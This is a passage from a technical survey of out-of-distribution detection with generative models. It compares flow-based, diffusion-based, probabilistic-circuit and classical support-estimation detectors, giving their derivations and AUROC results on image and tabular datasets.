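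They also proposed a test of the noise vector itself. If an image comes from the training source and the flow is accurate, the 3,072 entries of its noise vector should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. The method runs two checks:

- The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the sorted entries with the Gaussian curve, and is large if they have the wrong mean, spread or shape.
- The power spectrum, which shows how strongly each frequency is present, should vary by about as much as its average. Patterns in the vector make it vary more.

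The method ranks each result against those of validation images and uses the larger rank as the score. Because the validation images are in-distribution, the user can set the false-alarm rate in advance without out-of-distribution data.

This test catches the spike because nearly all of the spike's entries are zero, which gives an Anderson–Darling statistic of about 1,186, compared with an average of 1 for genuine samples. Like every detector, it also has blind spots. For example, a noise vector whose second half repeats the first in scrambled order would usually pass both checks, even though a Gaussian never produces such a vector.

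The AUROC values below all come from flows of the same design, one for each training set:

| Trained on | Foreign images | Likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | Compressed length | Noise vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
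| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

The likelihood still reverses the ranking of house numbers under this much newer kind of model. Typicality and the density of states only partly correct that ranking, and they do worse than guessing on CIFAR-10 against CelebA. On the same pair, Morningstar and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.976 for the density of states with Glow. The models differ, but how the images were prepared may matter as much. Bomatter and colleagues cite a diffusion-based detector whose AUROC on this pair was 0.999 when its designers enlarged the smaller images and 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones. The first score was higher because enlarging leaves a blur that is trivial to detect.

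The typicality test ranked CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds as the most foreign images. CIFAR-10 contained both the most and the least probable images in the comparison with SVHN, so a test that flags extremes flags genuine images first. The noise-vector test also does poorly on some of these pictures, because the flow fails to turn a large flat background into proper noise. The noise-vector test still averaged 0.85 over 19 kinds of artificial damage to CIFAR-10 photographs, such as blur, snow and compression, compared with 0.78 for the density of states and 0.59 for the likelihood.

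Choi, Jang and Alemi had earlier suggested training several models and subtracting the variance of their log-likelihoods from the average, expecting the variance to be higher on out-of-distribution images. This correction did badly in this comparison. Bomatter and colleagues got 0.332 with five flows, because the variance was about as high on in-distribution images as on out-of-distribution ones. Nalisnick and colleagues also could not reproduce the method's success on house numbers.

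Of the tests discussed so far, the noise-vector test gives the clearest evidence that a trained generator contains information about its data that its likelihood doesn't capture. It needs no second model, out-of-distribution data or outside features. It does assume that out-of-distribution images produce irregular or patterned noise, and its score of 0.671 for CIFAR-10 against faces shows that this assumption often fails for that pair.

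### Noise scaled by similarity

The entropy argument in the last section suggests another way to repair the ranking, which is to add noise to the foreign images. Faint noise did bring down the likelihood of house numbers in Kim and Yoon's experiment, but in practice nobody can add it only to the foreign images. Their 2026 method, *Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation* (SPEM), uses similarity to the training data to decide how much noise each image gets:

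1. Pass every training image through ResNet-152, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and store the resulting features.
2. For a test image, find the largest cosine similarity $\lambda$ between its features and any stored ones.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $0.4(1-\lambda)$ to the image. A similarity of 0.9 gives 0.04, and a similarity of 0.6 gives 0.16.
4. Score the noisy image with the flow's log-likelihood, where a low value marks it as foreign.

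With a residual flow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against SVHN rose from 0.026 to 0.992. Across ten pairs of datasets, the lowest AUROC was 0.921, whereas the typicality, ratio and complexity methods each fell below 0.4 on at least one pair.

Two further experiments show where the success comes from. When Kim and Yoon gave the flow only the noise, without the image, the AUROC was 0.994. The flow assigns lower density to stronger noise, so its output then simply reflects $\lambda$. Used directly, without any flow, $\lambda$ matched or beat SPEM on nine of the ten pairs. The results therefore show that ResNet-152 can recognise foreign images, but we learn almost nothing about the flow from them. Kim and Yoon don't claim to beat the similarity score, and present the method mainly as a demonstration that entropy drives a flow's likelihoods.

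The flow did add something when the real similarities were replaced with random ones that barely separated the two datasets. For SVHN against CIFAR-10, SPEM then scored 0.816, while the random similarities alone scored 0.759. But the flow's likelihood had already scored 0.997 on this pair without any noise, so the noise mostly destroyed information. The method assumes that foreign images look unfamiliar to an ImageNet classifier, which is reasonable for photographs but much less so for DNA, for example.

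### Testing a batch with a probabilistic circuit

The typicality test needs familiar data to set its threshold by bootstrap. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoid the bootstrap by using a *probabilistic circuit*, a model that allows more exact calculation. The circuit is a network that builds a distribution over many variables by multiplying simple distributions over single variables and taking weighted averages. Each node is itself a distribution over some of the variables. If the circuit has a suitable structure, one can compute exactly the probability of any combination of values and the averages of many other quantities.

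Their test evaluates a chosen set of nodes on each input, which gives a vector of probabilities in place of a single likelihood. It averages the vectors over a batch of $T$ inputs and measures the distance to the average that the circuit predicts. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the vector under the circuit, which one can also compute exactly. The test flags the batch if the distance exceeds

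$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) + z\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}}{T}}$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix and $z$ is 1.64 for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

They trained circuits on one class from each of five tabular datasets and treated the other classes as foreign. The test caught 4% of foreign inputs one at a time, no better than chance at that false-alarm rate, but it caught 72% of batches of 10 and 99% of batches of 100. The typicality test caught 35% of the batches of 10 and 61% of the batches of 100. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the typicality test because its reference values came from the circuit's samples, and Nalisnick and colleagues had found that this version works worse.

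The test assumes that a whole batch comes from one source and that foreign sources shift the average probability at some node. It also currently works only for discrete data. But the circuit supplies everything the test needs, including the threshold, so when the test works, the information it used must have been in the generative model.

That reliance on the circuit becomes a problem with large batches. The threshold shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ while the gap between the circuit and the real data stays the same, so a large enough batch of genuine inputs will also trigger a false alarm. For batches of 1,000, Bhumika K and colleagues measured false alarms on 17.8% of genuine batches from the tables and 17.8% of those from MNIST digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels. The rate was 82.3% on full-resolution digits, which are harder to model. A tolerance taken from real validation data, as in the typicality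 test, allows for at least part of this gap.

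## What diffusion models learn about the shape of the support

A diffusion model learns which way to move a noisy image to make it more probable. It doesn't directly learn a likelihood, which most of the tests in the last section start from. At low noise levels, the direction it learns depends almost entirely on where the support is, and very little on how probability spreads over it. So a diffusion model might get the density wrong and still learn the support, which is all a support detector needs.

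### How training produces scores

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. Let $y$ be the noisy image made by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of a training image $x$, and let $D(y,\sigma)$ be the network's estimate of $x$. Each training step picks $\sigma$ at random and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared distance between $D(y,\sigma)$ and $x$.

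Many clean images could have led to the same $y$, so the best possible guess is their average, weighted by how probable each one is given $y$. Tweedie's formula connects that average to the score:

$$D(y,\sigma) = y + \sigma^2\,\nabla\log p_\sigma(y)$$

Here $p_\sigma$ is the density of the noisy images. The network's correction $D(y,\sigma) - y$, divided by $\sigma^2$, estimates the score of $p_\sigma$. This density is broad when $\sigma$ is large and concentrates around the data as $\sigma$ falls. The sampler starts at large $\sigma$ and follows the estimated scores as $\sigma$ decreases.

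### Distance first, density later

The theory of this process usually assumes the *manifold hypothesis*. A small colour photograph has 3,072 values, but photographs vary in far fewer ways, so they should lie on a curved surface of much lower dimension, the *data manifold*. This surface is then the support, and it has no volume in the space of all images.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, worked out what $p_\sigma$ looks like near such a surface when $\sigma$ is small. (They are not the Li and colleagues who tested the Diffusion Transformer.) Let the surface $\mathcal M$ have $n$ dimensions inside a space of $d$, and let $\bar x$ be the point of $\mathcal M$ nearest to $x$. Then

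$$\log p_\sigma(x) = -\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal M)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log p(\bar x) + H(x) - \frac{d-n}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + o(1)$$

where $p$ is the density along the surface, $H$ depends on how the surface curves, and $o(1)$ stands for an error that vanishes as $\sigma$ goes to zero. The term with $d-n$ is the same for every $x$. The expansion needs a smooth closed surface without edges, a density that is positive everywhere on it, and an $x$ close enough to have a single nearest point.

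Of the terms that differ between points, only the distance term grows as $\sigma$ shrinks. At $\sigma = 0.01$, being 0.1 away from the surface lowers a point's log-density by $0.01/0.0002 = 50$ nats, while a twofold difference in density between two places on the surface changes it by 0.7 nats. At $\sigma = 0.001$, the same distance lowers it by 5,000 nats, and the twofold difference still changes it by 0.7.

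The same imbalance appears in the score, which the network has to learn. At $\sigma = 0.01$ and a distance of 0.1 from the surface, the score's pull towards the surface has size $0.1/0.0001 = 1{,}000$. If the density along the surface doubles over a distance of 1, it contributes about 0.7 to the score. An error of one percent of the total is about 10, which is enough to hide the density's contribution but barely changes the pull.

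Li and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let $E$ be the largest difference, anywhere in a region around the surface, between the exact score and the score of the distribution that the sampler actually produces. They let $\sigma$ go to zero and find three regimes:

| Size of the score error $E$ | Where the samples end up |
|---|---|
| Of lower order than $1/\sigma^2$ | On the surface, but with no guarantee about how they spread over it |
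| Stays at a constant size | On the surface, possibly with any smooth distribution at all |
| Goes to zero | On the surface, with the true density |

An error of at most $E$ in the slope of the log-density changes the difference in log-density between two points by at most $E$ times the length of the path between them. With $E = 10$, $\sigma = 0.01$ and a path of length 1, the difference is off by up to 10 nats. A point 0.1 off the surface has a true log-density 50 nats lower than a point on it, and the learned difference is still at least 40 nats, so samples almost never land there. But the learned density ratio between two points on the surface can be wrong by a factor of up to $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

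They checked this on an ellipse in the plane, where the true density is known. A trained network sampled at $\sigma = 0.01$ produced a distribution far from the true one. They then multiplied the learned score by $\sigma$ raised to a power between 0 and 2. As $\sigma$ shrinks, this makes the density term fade while the pull towards the surface still grows. In the limit, the samples spread evenly over the surface, and an error in the score of lower order than $1/\sigma^2$ is again small enough for this to hold if the power is chosen to suit it. The method worked on the ellipse, and it made the images for a given prompt slightly more varied in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a large text-to-image model.

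*Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the same split to study training. Near the surface, the exact score is the sum of the pull $-(x - \bar x)/\sigma^2$, a bounded part that contains density and curvature, and a remainder of order $\sigma^2$. One denoising step from $x$ therefore lands on $\bar x$ up to an error of order $\sigma^2$, so denoising at low noise is nearly the same task as projecting onto the support. An error of $\delta$ in the score moves the landing point by $\sigma^2\delta$. At $\sigma = 0.01$, a score error of 100 moves it by 0.01.

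One proposed method, called collapse and refine, trains in two stages. The first trains a network to learn the projection at low noise. The second freezes that network and fits the remaining bounded part by a regression that has no bad local solutions. For very wide networks and unlimited data, there is a proof that the training of the projection approaches the best possible denoiser, and that the regression's statistical error rate depends on the dimension of the surface instead of the number of pixels. Ordinary diffusion training fits both parts at once, so the proof doesn't establish that an ordinary model learns them in this order.

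Both papers build on earlier findings. Li and colleagues credit Pidstrigach (2022) with conditions under which accurate scores concentrate samples near the manifold. They credit Stanczuk and colleagues with a way to estimate the manifold's dimension from a trained model, which works because the score points straight at the manifold at low noise. The two papers' new result is how much error each task tolerates.

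### Why the geometry may not help a detector

If the learned score were exact around every input, the length of the denoiser's correction at low noise would be the input's distance to the support. Detecting inputs outside the support would then only require flagging those with long corrections.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that, because it concerns where generated samples end up. Li and colleagues list two gaps between the theorem and practice. First, they assume a bound on the score of the final distribution and don't track how errors build up along the sampler's path. Second, their bound has to hold at every point of the region, while training only reduces an average squared error.

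That average covers only noisy versions of the training images, both in the loss that Huang and colleagues write down and in ordinary diffusion training. This is why training does not correct a diffusion model's density at the cartoons described two sections ago, and something similar applies to house numbers. The house number in that section's example differs from the nearest photograph by 20 grey levels in each of its 3,072 values. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the two images are about 4.3 apart. At $\sigma = 0.1$, a noisy copy of the house number is typically $e^{945}$ times less probable as a noisy copy of that photograph than as a noisy copy of the house number, so training at this noise level will never include anything like it. At $\sigma = 1$ the difference in log probability is only about 9 nats and training does cover such inputs, but noise that strong hides most of the picture.

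This doesn't affect a generator, because its sampler is already near the training data by the time $\sigma$ is small. But a detector queries the network on inputs far from the training data, where the output depends on the architecture's inductive biases. These biases can be quite general. For example, the Diffusion Transformer restored close-ups of textures that were not in its training set.

### Densities that spike on thin sets

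Models trained by maximum likelihood have a related problem, which *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2022) calls *manifold overfitting*. When the data lie on a surface with zero volume, a model's density can rise without limit everywhere on that surface while its total probability stays at one. The likelihood then goes to infinity whether or not the model distributes probability correctly along the surface.

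In their smallest example, the data are $-1$ with probability 0.3 and $1$ with probability 0.7, and the model is a mixture of two narrow Gaussians with a shared width. Suppose the Gaussians are centred on the right points but have weights 0.8 and 0.2. At any given width, the wrong weights lower the average log-likelihood by 0.58 nats, while halving the width raises it by 0.69. A model with the wrong weights and half the width therefore has a higher likelihood than one with the right weights at the original width. Since nothing stops the width from shrinking, the gain from correcting the weights is small next to the gain from narrowing. A VAE they trained on these data gave the point $1$ a probability of 0.53 instead of 0.7.

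The general theorem says that any smooth distribution on the manifold is the limit of a sequence of densities that grow to infinity at every point of the manifold and fall to zero away from it. More data doesn't help, because the argument already assumes the exact data distribution. Held-out images don't expose the problem either, because they also lie on the manifold and so get the same enormous densities as the training images. A model that had memorised its training set would instead give them low densities.

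This is fairly good news for support detection, because a density that is infinite on the manifold and zero elsewhere identifies the support perfectly, even though it is a poor density estimate. But the theorem only shows that such densities exist and that maximum likelihood doesn't distinguish them from the correct one. A trained model never reaches that limit, and nothing prevents its density from also spiking on another thin set that contains no data.

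They propose compressing the data first, for instance with an autoencoder, and fitting the density to the short codes. For house numbers, a VAE followed by a normalizing flow on its 20-dimensional codes reached a Fréchet Inception Distance of 52.9, against 311.5 for the VAE alone, where lower means closer to real images. Adding Gaussian noise to the data before training a larger VAE hardly helped (302.2). The same construction gives a GAN a density, which it otherwise lacks. However, the density is defined only on the learned surface. An image off the surface gets the density of whatever point the encoder and decoder map it to, so a detector would also have to check how far that point is from the image.

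### High density with almost no probability

In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) propose that density spikes on thin sets without data explain why image models rank images of house numbers above photographs but never generate them. They illustrate this with a three-dimensional mixture of two clusters. The familiar cluster is a thin sheet, wide in two directions, and the foreign one is a thin thread, wide in one, with almost no weight in the mixture.

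If the width is 1 in the wide directions and $10^{-9}$ in the thin ones, and the thread has a weight of one in a million, the density at the centre of the thread is $10^{-6}/10^{-9} = 1{,}000$ times that at the centre of the sheet, but only one sample in a million comes from the thread. Each further dimension that the foreign cluster lacks multiplies its density by the ratio of the two widths. With a ratio of 10 and a hundred missing dimensions, the factor is $10^{100}$, so a spike can have a higher density than the sheet even when its weight is far too small for it ever to appear in a sample.

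This also explains the direction of the effect. The model can give foreign images high density and still rarely generate them if they vary in fewer ways than the training data, but not if they vary in more ways, because high density would then give them a lot of probability.

So the missing information is the *local intrinsic dimension*, the number of directions in which one can move from an image while staying on the model's own manifold. Kamkari and colleagues estimate it from the trained model:

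- For a diffusion model, they add a little noise to the image many times and compute the score each time. These scores point towards the manifold, so together they span the directions that leave it. Subtracting the number of such directions from 3,072 gives the dimension.
- For a normalizing flow, they count the directions in latent space that noticeably change the output.

In both cases one has to decide which directions are too weak to count, and they set that cutoff from the training images. The detector then uses two thresholds. It flags an image if the likelihood is low, and also if the likelihood is high but the dimension is low. The AUROC figures below show what the dimension adds:

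| Trained on | Foreign images | Flow, likelihood | Flow, both | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Unlike several of the corrections in the last section, this one doesn't reduce performance on the pairs where the likelihood already worked. The complexity correction and the likelihood ratio, run on the same flow, scored 0.771 and 0.302 in the last row. This correction also uses only information from the generator, with no second network or outside features.

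These figures overstate the performance a user would get, for two reasons. The detector has two thresholds, so many settings give the same false-alarm rate. The AUROC here uses the best setting for each rate, which a user can't identify without seeing the foreign images. The dimension also partly measures how simple an image is, so it separates digits from clothing but is much less effective at separating faces from CIFAR-10 images. Kamkari and colleagues report that their dimension estimates for diffusion models differ a lot from those of established methods, and suggest that the detector works because it needs only the ranking of the estimates.

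They take a middle position in the dispute between the typical set and estimation error. They agree with Zhang and colleagues that CIFAR-10 and SVHN very plausibly share no images, but reject poor fit as the explanation, because the model's own samples also get lower likelihoods than the SVHN images. The two accounts don't conflict much, because if the true density at an SVHN image is zero and the model's is huge, the model has made an estimation error. Zhang and colleagues showed that this kind of error can leave the samples and the training loss almost unchanged.

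### Reconstruction error and why it reverses

A detector built on a diffusion model doesn't need to compute a density. It adds noise to the input, uses the model to remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. A model trained on faces should turn a noisy house number into something more like a face, so this distance should be larger for images unlike the training data.

It often isn't. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, work out exactly when. Let $p$ be the familiar source, $q$ the foreign one, and let the detector use the best possible denoiser for $p$. Write $V_p$ for the average error of that denoiser on noisy images from $p$, and $V_q$ for the average error that the best denoiser *for $q$* would make on noisy images from $q$. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the foreign images' average error minus the familiar images' average error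 is

$$\Delta = \underbrace{V_q - V_p}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{\sigma^4\,\mathbb E_q\|\nabla\log p_\sigma - \nabla\log q_\sigma\|^2}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

We can derive it by comparing the detector's denoiser with the best denoiser for $q$ on a foreign image. The detector's error is the sum of $V_q$, the error that remains even with the best denoiser for $q$, and the squared distance between the two denoisers' outputs. There is no cross term because the errors of the best denoiser for $q$ average to zero given the noisy image. By Tweedie's formula, the squared distance is the mismatch term.

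Unlike the mismatch, the difficulty term can be negative, which happens when foreign images are easier to denoise than familiar ones. In the Gaussian example from two sections ago, familiar values have standard deviation 1 and foreign values have standard deviation 0.5. With added noise of standard deviation 1, the best denoiser for the familiar data halves every value and has an average squared error of 0.5. The best denoiser for the foreign data would have an error of 0.2, so the difficulty term is $-0.3$. The mismatch, which is the mean squared difference between the two denoisers' outputs on foreign data, is 0.1125, so the total is $-0.1875$ per value. Over 3,072 values, this makes the foreign images' errors lower by 576, far more than they vary from image to image, so the AUROC is practically zero even though the denoiser is exact.

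The same thing happens with real images. Javid and colleagues tested diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, with SVHN as the foreign set and another model trained on SVHN to estimate $V_q$. The difficulty term was negative for both pairs, and the mismatch term was only 18% to 51% of its size, so the error was lower on SVHN's house numbers than on the CIFAR images. The sum of the two estimated terms was within 8.3% of the measured gap.

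The Gaussian example is a counterexample to the claim in *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) that a single denoiser makes larger errors on foreign images than on familiar ones. The paper infers this from the true statement that, on images from $q$, the best denoiser for $p$ does at least as badly as the best denoiser for $q$. The inference fails because that statement compares two denoisers on the same images, whereas a detector compares one denoiser's errors on two kinds of image.

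### Uncertainty as a signal

EigenScore measures how uncertain the clean image is given a noisy one, rather than the reconstruction error. Miyasawa's identity gives the covariance of the possible clean images as $\sigma^2$ times the matrix of derivatives of the denoiser, so one can estimate it by nudging the noisy image in some direction and measuring how far the output moves. EigenScore repeats this to find the few directions with the largest variance, adds up those variances over several noise levels, and flags images with a large total.

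The case for this score is clearest when the familiar data form separate groups. Javid and colleagues analyse two parallel sheets with the foreign data halfway between. A version with points is easy to calculate. Let the familiar data be $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability and let every foreign input be 0:

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Error, familiar | Error, foreign | Variance of the cloud, familiar | Variance of the cloud, foreign |
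|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 |

Under heavy noise the denoiser can't recover the original point and outputs something near 0, which happens to be right for the foreign input. The error therefore ranks the two inputs incorrectly. The variance ranks them correctly at both noise levels, as the theorem for sheets implies, though the difference is tiny at $\sigma = 2$.

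In the Gaussian example, the variance cannot distinguish foreign inputs from familiar ones. The best denoiser halves every input, so its derivatives are the same everywhere and the AUROC is 0.5. Measurements on trained networks are mixed. With house numbers as the foreign set, Javid and colleagues found that the sensitivity of the network's output was about the same on foreign and familiar images, or lower on the foreign ones, but that the sensitivity of the layers before the output was clearly higher on the foreign ones.

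DUO uses that finding. It nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions, measures how strongly one intermediate layer responds, and combines the result with the reconstruction error. It picks the layer that best separates training images from rotated or flipped copies of themselves, and sets the weight between the two signals using familiar images, so setup requires no foreign images.

### The detectors side by side

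Javid and colleagues compared 13 detectors on 12 pairs of datasets. Besides EigenScore and DUO, the table shows three earlier ones that use diffusion models:

- *DDPM-OOD* (Graham and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the image from many noise levels. It compares the result with the original partly through a pretrained network that judges visual similarity, so it isn't the raw error discussed above.
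- *LMD* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) hides part of the image, lets the model fill it in, and compares.
- *DiffPath* (Heng and colleagues, 2024) follows the path from the image to noise and records how large the score is and how fast it changes. It uses one network for every task, here one trained on faces.

| Trained on | Foreign images | DDPM-OOD | LMD | DiffPath | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
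| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.821 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.618 | 0.601 | 0.554 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.642 | 0.834 | 0.885 | 0.873 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.462 | 0.569 | 0.475 | 0.642 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.595 | 0.887 | 0.427 | 0.544 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.992 | 0.950 | 0.964 | 0.888 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.872 | 0.328 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
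| Average of all 12 pairs | | 0.817 | 0.771 | 0.784 | 0.838 | 0.897 |

(For DiffPath, "trained on" means only which dataset counts as familiar.)

EigenScore and DUO score 0.88 at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, using a model trained on CIFAR-10 alone. This result stands out because the two datasets have nearly the same low-level statistics, and the likelihood tests of the last section scored little better than chance on them. When the model is trained on CIFAR-100 instead, the two methods score only about 0.65, presumably because a model that covers CIFAR-100's hundred kinds of object also covers most of what appears in CIFAR-10's ten.

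DUO also did well on larger images. With a model of faces at 256 by 256 pixels, it averaged 0.999 against animal faces and microscope images, while the best earlier detector in the comparison averaged 0.826. DUO runs the network 197 times per image, which takes 0.28 seconds. EigenScore runs it 7,000 times and takes 9.5 seconds, and LMD takes more than three minutes.

These numbers are sensitive to small choices. EigenScore averaged 0.869 on the same 12 pairs when Shoushtari and colleagues tuned the noise levels on validation data, and 0.834 when they used the same settings for every pair. With those fixed settings, plain reconstruction error averaged 0.652. The table in DUO lists an AUROC of 0.545 for a diffusion model's likelihood on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, while Kamkari and colleagues measured 0.064.

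Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, tried to remove such differences. They gave every detector the same trained network, the same image preparation and matching noise levels, and counted how often each one ran the network. They did this with two kinds of diffusion network. The averages over 12 pairs differ a good deal from those above:

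| Detector | Average AUROC, two kinds of network | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | 0.550 and 0.559 | 364 |
| DiffPath | 0.778 and 0.792 | 10 |
| Internal snapshots | 0.887 and 0.916 | 1 |

DiffPath still performs well here, but DDPM-OOD drops to little better than guessing. Close-ups of textures replace some of the datasets in DUO's comparison, but the larger change is in the network. DDPM-OOD assumes a model trained on the familiar data, whereas this comparison uses a single network trained on CIFAR-10 for every familiar set, including faces and house numbers. There is no particular reason to expect that network to reconstruct faces better than house numbers, even when faces are the familiar set.

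Rouzoumka and colleagues propose the *internal snapshots* method in the last row. They add a little noise to the image, run the network once, and read the activity of two of its layers. For each channel, they compute the mean and standard deviation over the image, and they flag the image if these values are far from those of the familiar set. The method uses the familiar set only to compute these reference values, and the network is not trained on that set unless it is CIFAR-10.

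Replacing the network with one trained on faces changed the scores little (0.908 and 0.928). So the network acts as a general extractor of image features, much as EfficientNet did for the flows three sections ago. We can conclude from a good score that the features are useful, but not that a generator can recognise the support of what it generates. Of the familiar sets, the CIFAR-10 network generates only CIFAR-10, which Rouzoumka and colleagues single out as still difficult.

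## Estimating the support directly, and measuring generators with the estimate

The detectors described so far start from a generative model or a density. Statistical methods can also estimate a support from examples alone. These methods can serve as detectors, and when applied to a generator's samples, they can measure how much of the data the generator reproduces.

### Balls around the data

Devroye and Wise proposed a very simple estimator in 1980. It places a ball of radius $\varepsilon_n$ around each of the $n$ examples $X_i$ and takes the union of the balls, which *Optimal rates of convergence for persistence diagrams in Topological Data Analysis* (2013) writes as

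$$\hat S_n = \bigcup_{i=1}^n \bar B(X_i, \varepsilon_n)$$

An input counts as familiar if it lies within $\varepsilon_n$ of some example. The radius shrinks as the number of examples grows.

One way to measure the error is the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point of either set lies from the other set. The examples alone do as well as the balls by this measure, but a detector still needs the balls because it would reject every new input without them.

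According to *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function* (2019), Cuevas and Rodríguez-Casal showed in 2004 that the Hausdorff error in $p$ dimensions is of order $(\ln n/n)^{1/p}$ when the support has a smooth edge and the density doesn't fade to zero there. The table gives this rate, without its constant factor, for 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set.

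| Dimension $p$ | $(\ln n/n)^{1/p}$ for $n = 50{,}000$ | Factor by which $n$ must grow to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.015 | At least 4 |
| 10 | 0.43 | At least 1,024 |
| 100 | 0.92 | At least $10^{30}$ |
| 3,072 | 0.997 | At least $2^{3072}$ |

With three examples, the value in the last row would be 0.9997, so 50,000 photographs are hardly better than three. Rodríguez Casal (2007) studied a smoother estimator with an error of order $n^{-2/(p+1)}$, but halving that error in 3,072 dimensions still takes about $2^{1536}$ times as much data.

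The relevant dimension may be smaller than the number of pixel values. *Uniform Convergence Rate of the Kernel Density Estimator* (2018) gives convergence rates for Parzen-window estimates in terms of a *volume dimension*, which describes how fast the probability inside a small ball falls as the ball shrinks. For data on a surface, this is at most the dimension of the surface. A method that works with distances between examples therefore has a much better chance of succeeding if the data vary in ten ways than if they vary in 3,072, and well-chosen features can reduce the number of ways they vary.

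### Drawing one boundary instead of a density

Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, look for a simple region such that a new example falls outside it with probability at most $\nu$, a number the user chooses. They don't estimate a density, because a support detector never uses information about how probability spreads inside the region. This follows Vapnik's principle that, with limited data, one should avoid solving a harder problem as a step towards the one of interest.

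Their method is the *one-class support vector machine*. It maps each example $x_i$ to a point $\Phi(x_i)$ in a new space, where inner products are given by a kernel $k$, usually a Gaussian bump. It then looks for a flat boundary that has most of the points on one side and lies as far as possible from the origin:

$$\min_{w,\,\xi,\,r}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i - r \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle w, \Phi(x_i)\rangle \ge r - \xi_i,\ \ \xi_i \ge 0$$

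The vector $w$ sets the boundary's direction, $r$ sets its offset, and $\xi_i$ is a penalty for an example on the wrong side. In the original space the detector accepts $x$ if

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x_i, x) > r$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1 and none exceeds $1/(\nu n)$. With 1,000 examples and $\nu = 0.05$, no weight can exceed 1/50, so at least 50 examples must have some weight. Every example on the wrong side has the maximum weight, so there are at most 50 of those. Most other examples usually have weight zero and drop out of the sum. At $\nu = 1$ all weights are equal, and the detector is the Parzen window from the opening section with a threshold.

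### Level sets as a classification problem

A little noise makes even a perfect estimate of the support useless, as in the opening section's mixture of photographs and static. The level set avoids this problem. Statisticians also call it a *minimum-volume set*, because it is the smallest region that holds its share of the probability. We can find it by choosing the region $A$ that maximises $Q(A) - \rho\,\mu(A)$, where $Q$ is the distribution of the data, $\mu$ is a reference distribution that defines volume, and $\rho$ is a penalty per unit of volume. The best region contains exactly the points where the density $h$ of $Q$ relative to $\mu$ exceeds $\rho$.

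Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, showed that this is ordinary classification. Label the real data 1 and points drawn from $\mu$ as −1, and give the two groups total weights $s = 1/(1+\rho)$ and $1-s$. The probability that a point at $x$ has label 1 is then

$$\frac{s\,h(x)}{s\,h(x) + 1 - s}$$

which exceeds one half exactly when $h(x) > \rho$. A classifier that separates data from reference points has therefore found the level set. Its error rate is

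$$R = \frac{\text{share of data it rejects} + \rho \cdot \text{share of reference points it accepts}}{1+\rho}$$

Suppose the data are standard Gaussian and the reference is uniform between −5 and 5. With $\rho = 0.584$, the level set is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. It rejects 5% of the data and accepts 39.2% of the reference points, so $R = 0.176$. A detector that accepts everything below 1.64 also rejects 5% of the data, but it accepts 66.4% of the reference points, so $R = 0.276$.

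Steinwart and colleagues proved that the classification error approaches its minimum exactly when the detected region approaches the true level set. One can therefore compare two detectors on test data without any real anomalies and without knowing the density. No earlier method measured, from unlabelled data and with guaranteed accuracy, how close a detector came to the level set.

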